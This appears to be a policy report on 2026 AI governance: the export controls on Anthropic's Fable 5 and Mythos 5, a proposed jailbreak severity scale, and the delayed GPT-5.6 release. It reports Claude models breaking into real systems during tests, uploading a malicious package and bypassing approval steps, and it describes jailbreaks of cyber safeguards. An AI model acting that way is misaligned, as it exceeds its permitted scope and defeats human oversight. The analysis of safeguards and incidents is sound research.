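Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

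These incidents do not appear to have led to tighter limits on users. Fable 5.1 came out with looser cyber safeguards while the disclosures were still under way, and Anthropic described no new limit in response when it expanded trusted access in October or on its November page for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic tightened some safeguards during these months for other reasons. It introduced the stricter cyber classifier in June after the Amazon report, and in September it made copying the model's reasoning for distillation harder for new accounts.

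It makes sense to treat the incidents separately because Fable 5's classifiers exist to stop people from misusing the model, and nobody was misusing it here. The failures were in the test setup and the model's own conduct, so blocking more user requests would not have prevented them. Anthropic responded with work on alignment and security. It reported that Mythos 5.1 was significantly less likely than Mythos 5 to reach outside its test environment when given an impossible task, and less likely to excuse its actions by reasoning that it was in a simulation.

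The incidents are more relevant to trusted access, because vetted security teams use Mythos models with fewer cyber safeguards, often on tasks much like those in the tests. Any of these teams could make a similar configuration mistake. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 still sometimes bypassed approval steps, and said its tests covered impossible tasks less thoroughly than it would like. Checking that a customer is trustworthy does not address this risk. Before widening access further, Anthropic would need evidence that customers can contain the model and that the model behaves acceptably when containment fails.

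## The June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government restricted both models under export-control law, and Anthropic took them offline worldwide. The government lifted the controls 18 days later. Most of the public evidence about why comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in ending the controls.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

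Researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon called administration officials on the evening of June 11 to share the researchers' report. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. Both accounts could be true. Another source, close to the company, said Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release and nobody had objected.

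Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials knew this would happen and used export controls to force a full withdrawal. This is an inference, but it is consistent with officials' request for a withdrawal earlier that day.

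### What the order required

Bloomberg saw Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, and News Times reprinted its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had to obtain an individual licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. He cited laws on technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use, but did not explain why these two models needed the restriction.

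The requirement would last "until further notice". Lutnick described how to apply for a licence, but the public record does not show what evidence would be enough to get one or to end the requirement. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick which criteria he would use to rescind the requirement, who would decide, and how long it would take.

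An unnamed official came closest to giving an exit condition, telling Axios (as quoted in Transformer) that the model had to stay locked down until the government's "national security apparatus is hardened", possibly within a few weeks. Requiring evidence that defenders were ready was sensible in principle, since Anthropic had given a similar reason for restricting Mythos Preview in April. But nobody defined "hardened", and Lutnick gave a different reason when he relaxed the controls. The two gain-of-function suspensions had at least named a procedural step that would end them.

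### The partial approval and the lifting

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and talks continued almost daily. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The approval covered more than 100 US institutions, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5.

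Mythos 5 returned first, even though it had fewer safeguards and the reported bypass concerned Fable 5. Its main safeguard was the choice of who could use it, and the government could settle that with a list. Semafor had earlier reported US concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. A better classifier would not have addressed that concern. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department also assessed "diversion risks", the export-control term for the risk that a product reaches someone who should not have it.

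The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports Lutnick's explanation that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure "alignment" with US interests. Another developer could not test its own model against that explanation.

The government also kept some influence over Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. As of June 30, Anthropic had restored access only to the US organisations approved four days earlier, and was still coordinating with officials about the other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad. Many of the people who had lost access still did not have it.

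### The evidence about the reported bypass

Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

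If these results are right, the Amazon researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that an attacker could not have got elsewhere. The results are good evidence about what the researchers found, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have uncovered, because a weak model can match a strong one on easy problems and fail on hard ones. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but it did not report trying it on vulnerabilities that only such a model could find.

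Other accounts made the bypass sound more serious. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cites public reporting that the bypass gave access to the model's unrestricted cyber abilities, including finding previously unknown flaws and writing working exploits. On June 12, Anthropic had described the vulnerabilities as few, minor and already known, and had not mentioned the exploit code it acknowledged on June 30.

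Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report" and that defenders need this kind of help from AI. Hers is only one opinion, and Anthropic chose her, but she based it on the report itself.

Anthropic also worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well Fable 5 would resist a new one. Even for the known technique, the security benefit was probably small, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found could identify the same vulnerabilities. The classifier also produced more false positives in ordinary coding and debugging.

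The new classifier addressed a complaint about Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. By the end of June, Anthropic had shown that it could fix a reported bypass in about two weeks, even one it considered harmless.

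CAISI also tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but gives no figures. CAISI was independent of Anthropic but part of the department that had issued the order. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new ones were probably not the only reason the government lifted the controls.

Some independent evidence came a month later from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, which tested how much it would cost to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that the safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 after its return, so the result is stronger evidence for bringing it back than against suspending it.

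### The commitments and the wider bargain

When the controls ended, Anthropic made four commitments to the government, some of which extended existing work:

1. It would give designated government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. They could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release.
2. It would quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the new safeguards for testing, and provide its threat reports before publication.
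3. It would set up teams for joint research on AI security and supply computing power for government testing.
4. It would work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the industry.

The second commitment relates most closely to what went wrong in June, because officials would hear about a serious jailbreak from Anthropic and could test the repair themselves. The first might also help, but earlier testing alone might not have prevented the dispute. Anthropic says the US government had already helped red-team Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch.

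The other two may be worthwhile, but they have no bearing on whether Fable 5 was safe to restore. Computing power for government research, for example, does not make a classifier harder to defeat. Both are part of a wider bargain about how Anthropic and the government would work together on future models.

It is unclear whether the government demanded these commitments or Anthropic offered them. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick cited "significant progress" on the risks and added that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Bove points out that Anthropic relied heavily on federal contracts and was preparing a stock-market listing, which the threat of another shutdown could have endangered. A company in that position might agree to many things unrelated to the original risk.

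The tests, the new classifier and the commitments all came within the same few weeks, and the government did not say publicly which of them persuaded it. Other developers therefore cannot tell how much evidence would have been enough. A company with equally good test results but a worse relationship with the government might have waited longer.

### A severity score for jailbreaks

The dispute was hard to settle partly because there was no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. On June 30, Anthropic proposed a common scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposed scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

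The proposal has four criteria. Anthropic's published account allows only a partial assessment of the Amazon case.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | The reported Fable 5 bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts, beyond what widely available tools allow | Zero or very low, because weaker models produced the same results |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack | Apparently low, since it unblocked one kind of behaviour, though it found several vulnerabilities |
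| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill with AI | Not enough information |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Uncertain; researchers found it within three days of the release, but Anthropic did not say how difficult that was |

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a fuller draft. It adds the scores on the four criteria and converts the total into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If $g$ is the score for capability gain and $b$, $w$ and $d$ are the other three, the initial level is

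$$
L = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } g = 0 \\ f(g+b+w+d) & \text{if } g > 0 \end{cases}
$$

where $f$ converts the total into a level. Capability gain therefore has a special role. If the Amazon technique scored zero on it, the result would be CJS-0, however easy the technique was to find or use. With a score of even 1, the missing information about the other criteria would matter.

Reviewers can raise the initial level but cannot lower it. They might raise it because a jailbreak produced one exceptionally dangerous result, or because nobody could fix the jailbreak soon. The rule against lowering the level prevents a developer from using its discretion to improve a calculated score. But the developer may still score each criterion itself, and the capability score depends on which other tools it counts as widely available.

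Anthropic shows why timing matters with the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, because the draft assumes that no other tool could. The same jailbreak today would score CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. As in the gpt-oss case, the drawback of a moving baseline is that each new release can make the next jailbreak look less serious.

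Adding the scores also hides differences between techniques. If every criterion runs from 0 to 4, a technique that gives experts a major new ability but is narrow and hard to use might score 4, 1, 1 and 0. Another that gives little new ability but is easy to find and use might score 1, 1, 2 and 2. Both total 6, but a government would probably worry much more about the first. Reviewers could correct this by using their power to raise a level.

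The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, proposed its own four criteria in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). Three overlap with Anthropic's: how many requests a jailbreak works for, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people can obtain the technique. The fourth is depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a conversation or a long autonomous task. Depth is a useful addition because the UK institute's attack on Fable 5 worked on single questions within hours but took days to extend to longer tasks.

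CNAS also paid more attention to what the government should do with the result. It wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other models. Officials could then choose a proportionate response, such as asking for a repair, requiring broader changes to the safeguards, limiting access to verified users, or cutting off public access. This process would have given officials their own comparison with weaker models before they decided whether to restrict Fable 5. Neither proposal sets the level of severity at which a government should take a model offline, which was the main point in dispute.

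Work on a common scale continued into the autumn. On November 10, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to the first three of Anthropic's criteria.

A score is useful only if researchers can report what they find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* praised Anthropic's new reporting channel because anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement and because researchers may also tell other affected companies. The channel doesn't pay researchers and covers only cyber jailbreaks. The article called for similar channels for biological and other dangers.

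### Whether a narrow jailbreak justifies a recall

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic agreed to comply but objected that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic is right that the existence of a jailbreak cannot by itself be the test for recalling a model, because every safeguard in use has some weakness.

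But the government's standard seems to have been narrower than that. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. On this view, a bypass matters more in Fable 5 than in a weaker model because only its safeguards keep the public from using Mythos-level hacking capabilities. Few companies had such a model to recall in early June, though more would as others caught up.

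Officials also had reasons to act quickly. One was that they could reverse a suspension but not a leak. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", and CNAS describes reports that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken the model. If outsiders could do this within days, hostile governments might too. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) cites concern about military intelligence users in China and Russia.

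A suspension of a few days seems defensible on those grounds, even if the report later proved less serious than it first appeared. The remaining two weeks are harder to justify by the bypass alone. Anthropic had said on the first evening that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, and the government could have checked that quickly. The order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations using it to protect their systems, although the reported bypass was of Fable 5. Concern about Mythos partners' links to China may explain part of that, but a rule covering only those partners would have been much narrower.

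Anthropic supported letting the government stop unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but said this order did not meet that standard.

### Suspicions about motive and the lack of review

The government and Anthropic had been in conflict for months. In February, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that some people therefore suspected the government of targeting Anthropic. Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

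The suspicion that the government acted out of hostility to Anthropic is understandable but unproven. Amazon, whose report started the episode, is a major investor in Anthropic and would lose money if the government damaged the company. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 later in June at the government's request, which suggests that officials had wider concerns about powerful models. Neither fact rules out hostility as one reason for such a severe response. The suspicion would have been easier to assess if the government had published an explanation.

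Jeffrey Kessler, who leads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He declined to confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models.

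Kessler confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said none was required. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on one company by private letter without their formal approval. The need for speed is a reasonable argument for skipping that approval on the first night, but not for denying the other departments a formal role in deciding how long the restriction lasts.

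Representative Pramila Jayapal said the episode raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on model releases, but said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He added that developers now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the voluntary process in the president's June 2 executive order.

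### Doubts about legal authority

The order relied on two legal provisions. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Lawyers doubted that using a hosted model counts as an export, because users exchange text with the model but never receive its weights. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies had relied on to treat remote use of cloud software as outside the rules. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

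The department could reply that access does transfer technology, because a competitor that collects enough of a model's answers can train its own model on them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. People can also reconstruct source code from a compiled program, with difficulty, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled programs. Another theory is that some individual answers could count as controlled technology, but the order targeted the models themselves.

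The order's worldwide scope was also a problem, because the military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries and the order covered foreigners everywhere, including citizens of US allies. Mayer Brown called this scope unprecedented, but thought the model's reported hacking ability gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

That provision could have allowed the restriction to end once evidence showed that the risk of diversion was no longer unacceptable. Lutnick's reference to diversion risks on June 26 suggests that the department considered something like this. But the department would have had to explain what made the risk unacceptable for Anthropic or anyone else to use the condition. Just Security urged the department to publish the nature of the threat and the steps needed to reduce it. Mayer Brown suggested that the department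 could specify technical parameters for models of concern in a published control, so that every developer would know the threshold.

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may not rule on whether the order was lawful.

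## The delayed release of GPT-5.6 and the unpublished federal framework

Ten days before the export controls on Anthropic's models, President Trump signed an executive order that called government review of new AI models voluntary. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first model to go through something like that review. OpenAI delayed the model's general release by about two weeks at the government's request. The public record does not show what evidence persuaded officials to end the delay.

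### The executive order of June 2

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified process for testing how good AI models are at hacking and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models meet the threshold after consulting other offices.

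The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The framework would let a developer ask whether a model in development was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, had only a consulting role. The order states that nothing in this part authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

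The threshold depends only on hacking ability. As the order is worded, a model that could help people make biological weapons but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

The 30-day period was a compromise. According to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, an earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it over concerns that it would stifle innovation. The Brennan Center also noted that nobody knew what would happen if the period ended before officials had finished testing, or while they still disagreed with the developer about a fix. Because the process is voluntary, the developer could apparently release the model anyway.

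Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period comes before a release to "other trusted partners", not before a release to the public. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long partners may have exclusive access to the model. A developer and the government could therefore comply with the order and still keep a model from the public indefinitely.

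The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that giving agencies time to find vulnerabilities before a release may be beneficial. It also warns that there could be gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short, and that a government store of sensitive details about AI models could attract attackers.

### The limited preview

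GPT-5.6 was ready before the federal framework existed. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, were still building the framework when they asked OpenAI to limit the model's release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

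On June 26, OpenAI opened a preview of three versions, called Sol, Terra and Luna, with Sol the most capable. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that about 20 companies got access and that the government had approved each one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* puts this more mildly, saying that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. If Altman's description is right, the government was choosing OpenAI's customers during the preview.

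OpenAI complied but wrote that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and cyberdefenders. It accepted the delay as the quickest way to a broad release, and said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" in a public post.

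In the same announcement, OpenAI said that Sol did not reach "Critical", the company's threshold for the most dangerous hacking ability. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release. Its disagreement with the government was therefore mostly about who should control the phases.

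The announcement contains less information about how well the safeguards work. OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of computing, measured on a standard AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, but it did not say in the announcement how many it had found. Outside experts were also attacking the safeguards and would continue during the preview.

OpenAI hoped to learn from the preview whether legitimate users could do their normal work, which is evidence about false positives. The twenty approved companies could provide some of this evidence but, like Anthropic's vetted partners, much less about misuse.

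### What ended the delay

When the preview began, OpenAI had described something close to an exit condition. It said the government supported a broader launch soon, barring any concerns during a further period of testing. The condition depended on test results and favoured release, because the model would go out unless testers found a problem. But nobody said publicly what the tests would be or how serious a problem would have to be to delay the launch.

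Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" after more testing by CAISI and several meetings. OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The report relied on one unnamed source. Reuters' *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports* (2026) attributed the approval to the Commerce Department but could not verify it.

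A White House official disputed that there had been any approval, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began.

Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did not say what the changes were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). They might have been repairs to weak safeguards, tighter limits on some users, or minor adjustments that made officials more comfortable. These possibilities would support very different conclusions about whether the delay made anyone safer.

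The public knows who tested the model, roughly how long the process took, and that OpenAI changed something, but not what CAISI found, whether the changes fixed it, or which official was satisfied. OpenAI had promised to publish more test results with the general release, but those would be its own and would not explain the government's decision.

For Fable 5, by contrast, Anthropic at least described the reported bypass and the classifier that blocked it. FAR.AI later found that the safeguards on Sol held, which offers some independent reassurance, but the finding came too late to have influenced the decision.

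CAISI could have filled the gap, but the administration had reportedly told it to stop publishing its findings from tests of frontier models. A senator asked the White House about the reported instruction in a letter dated June 26, the day the preview began (U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026)).

### The framework that officials would not publish

On August 3, the White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but they did not plan to publish it.

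People briefed on the meetings described the framework's contents to Axios, whose *Scoop* of August 4, 2026 is the fullest public account. A covered model is closed, meaning its weights are unpublished. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the sources said the framework does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of who used it, and even the developer's employees would have limited access. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

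Companies were to submit versions as close as possible to the final product. This makes the evidence more relevant, since tests of an early version may not apply to the released one. It also means that testing reveals serious problems when the company is nearly ready to launch and has the least time to fix them.

The limit on employees is a useful addition. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) notes that an unreleased model was involved, and that earlier proposals had often overlooked companies' internal use of such models. A restriction on customers would not have affected that use. But limiting access for 30 days just before launch would not cover the months in which a company develops a model and uses it internally.

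Leaving out open models is harder to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can recall published weights. The framework covers only the releases that are easier to correct. It exempts even American companies that plan to publish equally capable weights. The administration may have seen little point in asking Chinese developers to submit their models voluntarily, but that does not explain the exemption for American companies. Some open-weight developers also disliked being left out, because they feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

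### Attempts to obtain the text

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of government power, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to government records. It sued on September 1. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says the group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government relied on.

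The government handed over 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". That month, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, but on October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the official list of these records, which includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31.

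The government withheld that document under three exemptions, which protect classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and internal deliberations or legal advice. The first is surprising because the June order classified the hacking tests but not the framework. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official had argued in August that the framework could stay private because the administration need not share everything that is unclassified. Officials may have classified parts of it later, or it may include details of the tests, but neither would obviously require them to withhold all seven pages in full.

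### Whether this amounts to licensing

The claim that the voluntary process amounts to a licensing system rests on what might happen to a company that refuses. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's steps together created such a system, though no single step did. The government forced Anthropic's models offline in June, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a request it openly disliked. On this view, the export controls work as a threat to every later developer, so the government does not need legal power to approve releases.

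Some conservatives and free-market advocates agree with the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and persistent critic of Trump. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, argued that the June order had set up an involuntary approval regime and that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", not even the administration. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, told people to expect something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's rules.

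As the White House can point out, the order itself left OpenAI free to refuse and set no penalty for doing so. But after Kessler warned in July that his bureau could limit the distribution of models whose developers did not follow the process, a company could hardly treat participation as optional. The only real test of whether it is optional would be for a developer to decline the review and release a covered model without consequences, and there is no public record of anyone trying.

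An informal system also gives companies fewer procedural protections than a formal licence, which usually comes with an application, a deadline and a way to appeal. Anthropic's customer could ask a court to set aside the export-control order. A customer kept out of the GPT-5.6 preview would have had more trouble bringing a challenge, because OpenAI's limits on access were officially voluntary.

Outsiders also cannot check whether officials treat competitors equally. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), a policy consultant's commentary, calls the list of approved organisations perhaps the most consequential part of the process, because early access is commercially valuable and nobody has published the criteria. Favouritism has not been established, but outsiders cannot rule it out while the criteria remain secret.

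### The case for secrecy and flexibility

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to do well on them, or to score just below the threshold, without making the models less dangerous. Foreign governments might also learn which attacks worry US officials most. Companies need confidentiality too, because they are handing over unreleased products, and the order calls for protecting their intellectual property.

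Flexibility also has advantages. Officials had little experience of reviewing models like these, and a detailed rule written in June might have been out of date by September. GPT-5.6 went from preview to general release in less than half the 30 days the order allows. Altman, who had objected to the delay, said afterwards that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next release to go more smoothly. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the classified benchmark has longer-term value, because a later mandatory system would need a reliable way to tell when a model has become dangerous.

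De Mooy accepts that governments may review such models before release and keep technical details classified, but she argues that they can publish a threshold without publishing the test. For decades, US export-control rules have stated the encryption strength or computing performance at which they apply, while the government has kept its assessment methods secret. An AI threshold would be less exact because hacking ability has no natural unit like the length of an encryption key. But officials could still describe the kinds of ability that trigger a review and the evidence they require.

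She also wants each review to have a maximum length, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. This would stop officials from delaying a model by not deciding. But if the reviewers are short of staff, a dangerous model could be released because nobody finished testing it in time. The Brennan Center reports that CISA has lost about a third of its workforce. The government would need enough testers and a quick way to impose a temporary restriction for release by default to be safe.

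None of the arguments for secrecy applies very well to the basic record of a review. Officials could report that they had examined a model for 20 days and asked for changes to its safeguards, without helping attackers or revealing a trade secret. In August, senators suggested a similar separation of public and secret material when they asked the administration to explain its policy within 30 days in an unclassified document, with a classified annex if necessary (U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026)).

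### Later releases

There is little public evidence of how later models passed through the process. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google said on July 21 it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Google did so before officials had completed the framework, and this shows only that they had access to the model.

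Several powerful models came out afterwards. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, and OpenAI released Astra the same month. On November 5, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and repairing software vulnerabilities. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) describes the model as having stricter protections against misuse. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 followed a few days after the GPT-6 Cyber announcement.

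It is unclear whether the NSA designated any of these as covered models, how long officials had them, or whether officials asked for changes. The lack of another public dispute like June's could mean that the process now works smoothly, that companies make concessions earlier and in private, or that officials have become less strict. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, so the later releases do not yet show developers what evidence is enough.

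### The request to pause cryptography research

In December, the NSA reportedly went further and asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data and communications secure, and to leave any additional work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Digg summarised the New York Times report of the request in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

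In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, the two companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

Secrecy is easier to defend here than for the framework, because publishing a weakness before people have repaired their systems could help attackers directly. Pausing the research is more debatable. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the work, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. If others are close to the same results, a pause by two American companies mainly delays defenders.

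The first public accounts include no condition for ending these limits, and it is unclear whether the NSA or the companies have set one. They could publish a condition without describing a weakness, for example by promising to widen access once the operators of affected systems have replaced the vulnerable parts.

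## Rules written in advance: company frameworks and proposed laws

Many AI companies have published rules for handling dangerous models before building them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, lists twelve developers with such rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set capability levels at which they would strengthen their safeguards, but they have written much less about when they may weaken those safeguards.

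### The precaution of May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. One of the policy's thresholds concerned models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. A model past that threshold needed a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included classifiers to block weapons questions and stronger defences against theft of the model's weights.

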